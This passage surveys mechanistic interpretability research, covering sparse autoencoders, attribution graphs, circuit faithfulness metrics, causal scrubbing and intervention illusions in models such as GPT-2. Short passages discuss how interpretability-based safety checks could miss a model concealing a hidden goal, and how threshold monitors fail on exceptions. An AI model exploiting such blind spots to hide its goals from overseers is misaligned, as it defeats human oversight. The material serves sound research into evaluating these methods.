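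A dictionary with good latents can still miss many concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of them in their largest SAE. The missing concepts tended to be rare, and the team estimates that a dictionary would need around a billion active latents to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The activations may still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can identify it together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are enough to pick out New York City. So someone who searches the dictionary for a worrying concept and finds nothing has learned little about whether the model represents it.

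### Casper's criticism

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve. The paper appeared about two weeks later, and in *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) judged that it had achieved everything he had thought likely and nothing he had thought unlikely. One result he had thought unlikely was finding and removing a harmful behaviour about as well as existing methods could.

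Casper called the paper's experiments brilliant and said SAE research was not misguided. But he objected that Anthropic had justified the work on safety grounds while showing mostly cherry-picked examples and no evidence that SAEs beat a baseline at a task engineers care about. He also complained that the paper did not cite the BERT result, although its method seemed prone to the same illusion.

A commenter asked whether the steering examples counted as a practical task. Casper gave two reasons why they fell short. First, the researchers had not compared steering with other ways of changing a model's behaviour, such as fine-tuning, though he granted that a fair comparison would be difficult because SAEs require so much computation in advance. Second, they had not fixed a list of desired changes beforehand. Researchers who look through millions of latents, pick one with an obvious meaning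 and steer with it show that some changes are possible, but not how often an SAE will have a suitable latent for the particular change an engineer needs.

Another commenter found a counterexample to the idea that weak activations reflect weakly related text. A latent labelled as the danger of uncontrollable AI was barely active on a passage that included "Destroy all technology other than their own". The commenter admitted to cherry-picking this passage, but one counterexample is enough to show that the pattern has exceptions. Such exceptions are a problem for a safety monitor that raises an alarm when activation exceeds some threshold. The passage doesn't show how common they are, just as the Golden Gate Bridge example doesn't show how common good latents are.

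Some commenters defended the choice of experiments. They argued that it was important to learn whether SAEs worked on large models, and that outside researchers could run many of the missing comparisons but could not repeat the scaling experiment. This is a good reason for Anthropic to have done the scaling experiment first, but it isn't evidence that the comparisons would favour SAEs.

Anthropic's wording of its results was harder to defend. It listed as a key result that "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". This is true of some features, but many readers will take it to mean that the method generally works. Casper worried about the effect on policy, because the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told governments that recent advances had resolved the problem of understanding models. Commenters put more of the blame on Andreessen Horowitz, since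 Anthropic's researchers had said openly that the problem was far from solved. Casper accepted this as basically fair but still thought that such broad statements contributed to the misconception.

### How often attribution graphs worked

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers about circuits made of latents. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a model arrives at a particular token in response to a particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers, which process each token position separately. Researchers can replace those layers with the transcoder to get a "replacement model" whose parts are easier to read. The graph's arrows show how much each latent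 contributes to later latents and to the output. The full graph is enormous, so researchers prune about nine tenths of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model on randomly sampled prompts. They excluded prompts where the original model was wrong, and those where it was at least 80 percent confident, because these would have been too easy. On the remaining prompts, their best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50 percent of the time.

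The graph for a single prompt describes a version of the model that uses a transcoder, adds a correction for everything the transcoder gets wrong, and holds the model's attention patterns fixed. This version gives exactly the same output as the original model by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism. The evidence has to come from changing activations in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph.

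Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

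In another case, Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". Similar interventions at other positions did not change the final word. This is good evidence that, in this couplet, the model was using a candidate final word well before it reached the end of the line.

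Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their published examples are successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". That fraction is a rough estimate, and researchers presumably try prompts that look promising, so the rate on randomly chosen prompts could well be different. They found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the transcoder missed the planned word or the model did not plan one.

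The researchers tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing the cases, and they fixed the labels and groups of latents before measuring the effects of an intervention. If they did this consistently, they chose cases because the graph looked interesting and not because the intervention had worked, which makes the intervention results more trustworthy than the case selection alone would suggest. However, they did not preregister their hypotheses, so readers have to rely on their account. They also warn that some agreement between graph and intervention is automatic, because their procedure holds certain activations at chosen values. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

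### The argument for qualitative work

Olah and his colleagues compared interpretability with microscopy in *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that set out the circuits programme. They argued that a field without agreed standards could still make progress by studying small pieces of a network closely enough to make specific, falsifiable claims about them. Lindsey and colleagues extend the comparison, arguing that people judge a microscope by the discoveries it makes possible, and that biologists needed a lot of plain description before they knew what was worth measuring. In their view, interpretability is at a similar stage and has not even settled what a feature is. A benchmark designed too early might give precise scores for the wrong thing.

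They also argue that testing a hypothesis is often easier than coming up with one. Once somebody suspects that a model plans its rhymes, a simple linear probe may be enough to check. But networks may develop mechanisms that nobody would think to look for, and researchers need a tool that can show them something they did not expect. They say an experienced person with a good graph can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes. They believe their case studies revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but call this a subjective judgement because they made no blinded comparison.

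The defence of a chosen example is strongest when the claim is only that something exists. A single well-tested couplet can refute the claim that language models choose each word without regard for later words, however many other couplets the researchers discarded. Similarly, one solid demonstration that a model was concealing a goal would be extremely important even if the method had failed on the previous hundred prompts.

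Chosen examples are useful evidence only if people can tell a real finding from an artifact of the method. Reading top examples can itself produce patterns, as it did with random directions in BERT. A young science may not need benchmarks for everything, but it does need controls, and controls are possible without a mature theory. Bolukbasi and colleagues needed only random directions, some extra text and annotators who did not know which sentences were which.

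### From one case to a general claim

Claims about frequency need a random sample, or at least an honest count of attempts. The rabbit couplet shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but a claim that it usually does so has to rest on the other poems, where the figure was about half. Showing that a circuit found on one prompt also explains similar prompts requires tests on new prompts.

Claims of completeness are even harder to support, because the researcher has to show that nothing important is missing. Templeton and colleagues said they had not shown that their code-error latent covered every kind of error, and they suspected that many other latents were also involved. Lindsey and colleagues said that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

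For safety, the most important claim is often about reliability: if a model were doing something dangerous, would the method reveal it? Suppose that there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that an inspection would find such a goal a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. These numbers are invented, though the quarter is borrowed from the success rate above. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal becomes

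$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.75}{0.10 \times 0.75 + 0.90} \approx 0.077$$

So a clean result lowers the risk from 10 percent to about 7.7. Repeating the inspection on other prompts would lower it further only if the method failed for different reasons each time. Lindsey and colleagues similarly conclude, without the arithmetic, that if their present methods found no problem in a model, this would be very modest evidence that the model is safe.

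Researchers can turn a good case study into a general claim by writing down what would count as success and then applying that standard to cases they did not pick. Research on rhyme planning already has such a standard. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a study in which Hanna and Ameisen set two tests that a claim of planning could fail: the model's latents must predict the word before the model writes it, and they must causally affect that word. If researchers ran both tests on a few hundred random couplets, the share that passed would be a lower bound on how often the model plans, since a transcoder can miss a planned word.

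## Do published circuits hold beyond the prompts they were found on?

Circuit researchers usually start from one narrow task and a few sentence templates, because they want prompts that the model handles the same way every time. The circuit they find may explain how the model does the task in general, or only how it handles those templates. They have examined this most closely for one circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

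### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how. They called the task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object, and generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time. The average difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other.

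A simple procedure gives the right answer: list the names, cross out any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure. They sort the heads into seven kinds:

| Kind of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", signals that the name has appeared before, and where |
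| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | Uses that copy to send the same signal as the duplicate token heads |
| S-inhibition | Carries the signal to the end of the sentence and turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
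| Backup name mover | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output, using a method they call path patching. For each head, they replaced what it sent directly to the output with what it would have sent on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. After finding the name movers this way, they used the same method to find the heads that influence them, and continued back towards the start of the sentence.

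The researchers also checked some of the roles separately. For example, a name mover that copies whatever name it attends to should do so for names in general. When they simulated this, each of the three name movers ranked the copied name among its top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit against three criteria. To test faithfulness, they replaced the activations of the heads outside the circuit with their averages on sentences with three different names. The circuit alone reached a logit difference of 3.10, 87 percent of the full model's.

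The second criterion, completeness, requires the circuit to include everything the model uses for the task. If a model has two identical mechanisms and can use either, a circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful but would leave out half of the explanation. To test completeness, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared their performance. The two performed similarly when the researchers removed random sets of heads or all heads of one kind. But when an algorithm searched for the most damaging sets, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference, which means the circuit leaves out something the model can use when those heads are removed.

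The third criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to matter in at least some conditions. Every head met this criterion, though for some the effect was only about 1 percent of the original logit difference.

Faithfulness was an easy test to pass. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers was about as faithful as the full one, and only the completeness tests showed that it was less complete. All of these tests left the model's MLP layers in place. GPT-2 small cannot do the task when all MLP layers after the first are ablated, so the score of 87 percent includes whatever those layers contribute.

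### What a faithfulness score depends on

A circuit may get part of its score from whatever the ablation leaves behind, so it is sensible to subtract the score of a model in which everything is ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{s_{\text{circuit}} - s_{\text{ablated}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model scores 4 on some task. If researchers ablate by setting activations to zero, the fully ablated model scores 0 and the circuit scores 3, so its faithfulness is 75 percent. If they use average activations instead, the fully ablated model scores 2 and the circuit, still the same set of heads, scores 2.5, so its faithfulness is 25 percent.

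The two scores differ because average activations preserve any information that is the same in every prompt, such as the fact that a name should come next. The fully ablated model already gets half of the full score from this information, and the formula subtracts the ablated model's score to measure only what the circuit adds. The 87 percent for the indirect-object circuit is a plain ratio without this subtraction. As a plain ratio, the score for the circuit in the second case would be 62.5 percent.

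Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much real scores depend on such choices. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination. The studies differed, for example, in whether they ablated whole components or only particular connections between them, and in whether they took replacement activations from one altered prompt or used an average over many.

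For the indirect-object circuit, nearly every choice affected the score. It was substantially higher when Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole heads. It was lower when the replacement activations came from single prompts instead of an average, and also when the researchers ablated every token position instead of only those the circuit leaves out. The score rose with the number of prompts in the average. It was also consistently higher when John came before Mary in the first clause, although that order doesn't affect who receives the drink.

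Faithfulness also depended on whether scores were averaged before or after being converted to percentages. If the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 2, averaging the scores first gives a faithfulness of 100 percent. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 75 and 200, which average to 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues computed the percentages first and got substantially higher figures. They also found that faithfulness varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's own score on those prompts was close to zero. A circuit can therefore have a good average and still behave quite unlike the model on many prompts.

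Some of this variation is legitimate, because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program rather than trained. The program reports what fraction of the letters so far are x. One connection in the model carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activations with those from another input changes nothing, which puts the connection outside the circuit, but replacing them with zeros destroys the positions, which puts it inside. An earlier study had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when testing three automatic circuit-finding methods, although the methods used activations from other inputs, and all three seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for the methods and the correct answer, all three recovered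 the circuit perfectly.

They conclude that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit unless researchers also specify the ablation and the metric. This explains why two reasonable scores can differ, but it doesn't validate the original result. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so ablating the remaining connections at those positions tests their claim most closely. The median score on that test was well over 100 percent, which means the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Exceeding the model's preference is also a failure to reproduce its behaviour.

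The same problem appears in another circuit. An earlier study had traced how a larger model recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues took the replacement activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit got none of the answers right, but it did far better with average activations. They point out that this does not refute the original study, which had only tried to find where the recall happens.

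### Are circuits better than random parts of the model?

A percentage is hard to judge without something to compare it with. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) instead used statistical tests, some of which take random circuits as a null model. They tested six published circuits, two of which came from compiled models like the one above, where the correct circuit is known. The other four came from trained models: the indirect-object circuit, a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73, an induction circuit, and a circuit that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

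Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit. The equivalence test requires the circuit to outperform the full model on about half of the prompts. The independence test requires the model's performance with the circuit ablated to be statistically independent of the full model's performance. The minimality test compares each connection in the circuit with connections from random paths added to the circuit. Removing an original connection should have a larger effect than removing most of the random ones.

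| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small, the only model in the group trained on a substantial amount of ordinary text, failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. This doesn't contradict the original finding that every head in the indirect-object circuit mattered, because a head can matter even if several of its connections don't.

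These tests are very strict in some ways and lenient in others. The equivalence test would reject a circuit that did worse than the model on every prompt, however small the difference, but would pass one that was far more confident than the model on half of the prompts and far less confident on the rest. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data show a clear violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real one.

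The circuits did better on easier tests. The indirect-object and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90 percent of the model's connections. The other two were clearly more faithful than random circuits with 30 percent. Ablating any of the four did significantly more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

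One odd result supports Miller's warning about methods. When ablation replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the indirect-object circuit or only the later-year circuit. This pattern disappeared when ablation set activations to zero instead. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality. Overall, their results support the claim that researchers had found important parts of these models, but not the stronger claim that a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task and nothing else.

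### Changing the prompt

All of these tests used the kind of prompt on which researchers had found the circuit. Wang and colleagues took a first step beyond such prompts. They reasoned that if the model rules out repeated names, it should struggle when both names appear twice. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, and the model's error rate rose from 0.7 to 23 percent. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was only 0.4 percent, so the added length did not explain the increase. This result counts in the circuit's favor because the circuit had led to a correct prediction about new prompts, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without it.

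The result also raises a problem. Crossing out every repeated name would leave no answer at all, yet the model was still right more than three quarters of the time. Wang and colleagues had run only the full model on these prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit too, on 200 prompts of each type:

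| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary appears once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

If the circuit worked as described, it should have failed on the new prompts, but it did much better than the model it was supposed to explain.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers evaluate circuits. In the original prompts, John is the only repeated name, so the circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but not from other words. During evaluation, researchers replace everything outside the circuit with averages. On the new prompts, where Mary also repeats, this cuts the second "Mary" off from those heads, so the circuit rules out only John, and the evaluation procedure in effect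 supplies the answer. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but within the circuit it attends mainly to "John".

The researchers repeated the original search on the new prompts to find out what the full model does. In each case, they found the same 26 heads with all of their original connections. The circuit for two Marys needed 10 more connections, starting from the second "Mary", and the circuit for three needed 20. With these additions, the circuits reproduced 77 and 79 percent of the model's logit difference, respectively.

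They also found a clue to how the model chooses between two repeated names. The three-step procedure does not depend on the order of the names, but both the model and the expanded circuit did better when Mary was named first in the prompt. One of the previous token heads also attended mostly to whichever name came first.

Nainani and colleagues describe the circuit as generalising "surprisingly well". This is fair for the heads, which seem to do similar jobs on all three types of prompt. But the published list of connections did not carry over to the new prompts, and the three-step procedure does not explain why the model usually gets them right. The test is also fairly easy, because the new prompts only add a sentence or two to the old ones and use the same small model and final clause. Measuring faithfulness more carefully on the original prompts could not have revealed the missing connections,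 because those prompts never repeat Mary's name.

Few other circuits have been tested in such detail. According to Nainani and colleagues, researchers tried the later-year circuit and an arithmetic circuit on varied prompts, but their comparisons were mostly qualitative. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies how varied inputs affect circuit discovery. Its title suggests that two searches could return different sets of connections even though the model is doing the same thing, which would complicate the question.

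### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness scores test whether a set of components is enough to produce a behaviour, but not whether researchers have correctly described what each component does. In 2022, Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Wang and colleagues had found the indirect-object circuit, proposed a stricter method called causal scrubbing. Researchers state which information each part of the circuit depends on, then replace that part's activation with one from a different input that matches in this respect. If the explanation is right, the output should not change. Miller and colleagues give the example of a component that supposedly detects whether a number is even. When the input is an even number, replacing the component's activation with one from any other even number should leave the output the same.

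In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues suspected that the duplicate token and induction heads mainly pass on where the repeated name first appeared, not which name it is. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had different names in the same positions, and the logit difference barely changed. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with a different position signal, the logit difference fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads, which receive that signal. A plain ablation could have shown that the duplicate token and induction heads matter, but not whether they pass on the position or the name.

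Causal scrubbing applies such replacements both inside and outside the circuit, and treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the full procedure often takes too much compute. Researchers have mostly used simpler related methods, such as path patching, which tests whether a path matters but doesn't require an explanation of each component.

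A hypothesis can also pass causal scrubbing because it rules out very little. If researchers claim that every component depends on every detail of the input, the method allows no replacements, so the output cannot change. A good result is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis was specific enough to permit many replacements.

### Three accounts of the same small networks

Testing on varied prompts cannot settle every dispute about a mechanism. Several groups of researchers have disagreed about how a network works even when it was small enough that they could check every possible input.

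Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. Given two permutations, the network has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are only 14,400 possible input pairs.

They concluded that the network represents each permutation $a$ as a matrix $\rho(a)$. These matrices have the useful property that multiplying them combines the permutations, so $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The network then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

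$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$, and $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer, because the product is then the matrix for changing nothing.

Their evidence looked strong. Two patterns predicted by this formula explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's output scores. When the researchers kept only those patterns, the network's error on test questions (its loss) fell by 70 percent. Ablating the components that were important according to the theory destroyed performance, while ablating the others did no harm.

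Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same type of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, each shared by a family of related permutations (a coset). In their account, a neuron adds one number for the first permutation to another for the second. In their main example, these numbers can be 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and they sum to zero exactly when the combined permutation puts a certain object in a certain position. A neuron also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so a second neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. With enough of these checks, the network can identify the answer without multiplying any matrices.

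Much of the same evidence can fit both accounts because they involve closely related quantities. A five-by-five matrix of zeros and ones can represent a permutation of five objects, with each entry showing whether a certain object ends up in a certain position. A probe or an ablation could confirm that a network uses these entries without revealing whether it multiplies the matrices or checks the positions. Stander and colleagues report that it took extensive effort to understand why the two interpretations diverged, and that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident even in such a simple setting.

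A third study, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), argues that both accounts missed much of the networks' internal structure, and offers an explanation that combines them. It supports this explanation with compact proofs, which are mathematical guarantees of a network's accuracy that take less computation than checking every input. Such a proof is possible only if the explanation captures enough of the network's structure to avoid that full check. The proofs succeeded for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks where they failed turned out not to fit the explanation.

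Later researchers built on the first account and kept parts of it. But it was incomplete, even though it had passed several tests, including ablations, and the network had only one hidden layer. Researchers should expect at least as much room for rival explanations in a language model, where they cannot check every input and can infer the wrong mechanism from a successful intervention.

### Benchmarks for circuit discovery

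One way to avoid such disputes is to test methods on networks whose circuits are already known. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers, each trained to carry out a simple program through a chosen circuit, so a method's answer can be marked right or wrong. On these networks, ACDC, an automatic method that ablates the model's connections one by one, was much better at finding the true circuits than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can switch off. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from a faster method that uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect.

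The networks in *InterpBench* are tiny, and each contains only one circuit, whereas a language model does many things at once. *InterpBench* therefore treats its benchmark as a minimum requirement, arguing that a method that fails on these networks will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Success on the benchmark is much weaker evidence about real models, whose backup heads and shared components can lead a method to wrong results. Miller's compiled example also gives reason to be careful about which circuit counts as correct, since even a known program can have two correct circuits under two kinds of ablation.

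*MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, lets researchers compare methods on shared tests. Its results support earlier findings in favour of attribution methods, which estimate how much each component contributes to an output. The benchmark also tested whether SAE latents help to locate variables already known to be involved in a task, such as the position of the repeated name in the indirect-object task. The results cast doubt on the latents' usefulness for this purpose.

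## Can a successful intervention point to the wrong mechanism?

Researchers intervene on activations to learn whether a model uses the information it encodes. But a patch can produce exactly the predicted output through a part of the activation that the model never used, and ablating an important component can do little damage to the output.

### A patch that opens its own pathway

The circuit experiments described so far mostly replaced the activations of whole components, such as attention heads. Researchers who want to find where a model represents one particular concept often patch a single direction within a component and leave the rest of the activation alone. To patch from input A into input B along a direction $v$ of length one, they compute

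$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the component's activations on the two inputs. This moves B's activation along $v$ until it is as far along that direction as A's.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a patch can mislead. Two dimensions are enough to see the problem. Suppose a layer's activation is always $(x, 0)$, where $x$ is 1 for French text and −1 for English text. The rest of the network depends only on the second coordinate, so the language information in this layer has no effect on the output. Now take a French input with activation $(1, 0)$, and patch from it into an English input with activation $(-1, 0)$, along the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations lie at $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$:

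$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, so the output changes. Patching from English into French gives $(0, -1)$, which shifts the output in the opposite direction. A researcher would see the output follow the language of the source text and might conclude that the model represents language along $v$ and uses that representation, although $x$ never affected the output.

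The direction $v$ combines a disconnected direction, $(1, 0)$, which varies with the concept but cannot affect the output, with a dormant direction, $(0, 1)$, which can affect the output but never varies on real inputs. Patching along either one alone leaves the output unchanged. Patching along their sum uses the difference in $x$ to push the second coordinate to a value it would never normally take.

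Researchers who search for the direction with the strongest effect are likely to find such a mixture. Along a direction $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)$, the same patch changes the second coordinate by $2\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees, where the two coordinates have equal weight. Replacing the whole activation would expose the problem in this example, because it turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(1, 0)$ and the output stays the same.

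### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. Some heads in this circuit signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name-mover heads use this signal to predict "Mary" rather than "John". The researchers looked for the signal in an MLP layer between these two groups of heads. The original circuit study had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

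They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it has the effect a hypothesis predicts. In this case, patching from a prompt with Mary and John in the opposite order should make the model prefer "John". They also trained a direction in the residual stream, the running total that each layer takes as input and adds its output to. They tested both directions on names and sentence templates not used in training.

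| Patched activation | Reduction in preference for the right name (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

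The reduction refers to the logit difference between the names, and a value above 100 percent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. Patching along the MLP direction removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name. Most of this effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. For that direction, Makelov and colleagues treated the part that the name movers ignore as disconnected, because later layers as a whole can respond to every direction in the residual stream.

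They argue that both ingredients should be available in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. The MLP takes its input from the residual stream, so its internal activation will vary with any signal that passes through the stream. That activation has 3,072 dimensions in GPT-2 small, but the layer's output has only 768, so at least three quarters of the activation's dimensions are disconnected. The MLP's output weights can also produce almost any change in the residual stream, including one that imitates the signal.

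If this explanation is right, what the MLP has learned should not matter. The researchers repeated the search using random MLP weights of matching scale as a null model, and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This result is their best evidence for the explanation.

### The reply from the method's developers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Some of them developed distributed alignment search, and Geiger had given Makelov's team extensive feedback on the original paper.

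They object that the MLP direction hardly worked, because it changed only about 4 percent of answers, compared with around 85 percent in their own study of another model. They regard 4 percent as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also give little weight to the 46.7 percent drop in the model's preference, since a preference can shrink by half without changing a single answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that this drop is still large for one component, since several components usually contribute to an answer and three with this effect would change it. Both points are reasonable. A researcher who accepted partial effects as partial evidence could easily have believed in this direction, though not one who insisted on changed answers.

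In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained directions in the MLP layers of the larger GPT-2 XL to change a single fact, for example by making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These patches often succeeded, but again only with the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. It therefore only had to make the model return one particular answer, and there are probably many ways to do that. This is a serious weakness of the factual experiment, but not of the indirect-object experiment, which was tested on new names and templates.

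Wu and colleagues' most technical objection is that a direction everyone considers faithful can fail Makelov's test. They use a toy network from Makelov's paper, which turns an input $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The output is always $x$, and the third coordinate carries it, so Makelov and colleagues call $(0, 0, 1)$ faithful and $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ illusory. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along $(0, 0, 1)$ gives the correct output, 5. But when Wu and colleagues remove this direction's disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and patch along the remaining $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, the output is only 1.8.

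That number depends on the scale chosen. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction of length one, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is shorter. Rescaling it to length one gives an output of 5, so the faithful direction passes, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the failure worse. But the illusory direction also passes once rescaled, because a network with a single output number has only one direction left after removing everything disconnected. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this toy network. It can be more informative in a real MLP, whose output has hundreds of dimensions.

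Both groups accept the algebra and expect such directions to be common, but they disagree about what the directions mean. Wu and colleagues argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so they see no reason why a faithful direction must avoid the disconnected part. They see the effects as facts about distributed representations that a good method should discover.

The two-dimensional example allows a similar reading. The activation $(x, 0)$ is the sum of $(x/2, x/2)$ and $(x/2, -x/2)$. One could say that both parts carry $x$ to the output and that their effects always cancel until a patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of the true mechanism that would rule out this reading. They find it implausible because the same cancellation would have to occur in almost every MLP layer between two communicating components.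 They also assume that MLP layers and attention heads are natural units of explanation. If researchers may freely mix activations from different components, it is much harder to call a direction illusory.

The random-weights result makes Makelov's reading more convincing if the aim is to learn what a model does on ordinary inputs. It matters less to someone who only wants to control the output, since patching along the direction does affect it.

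### When other components compensate

An intervention can also make an important component look unimportant. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a seven-billion-parameter Google DeepMind language model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They measured how much each layer's output directly added to the logit of the model's preferred answer. They then ablated each layer, replacing its output with outputs from other prompts, and measured how far that logit fell.

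Ablating a layer should lower the preferred answer's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, because ablation can also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output. In most layers, the fall was usually smaller than that. When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the logit also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Ablating a hypothetical middle layer that directly adds 10 to the logit would therefore lower it by only about 3.

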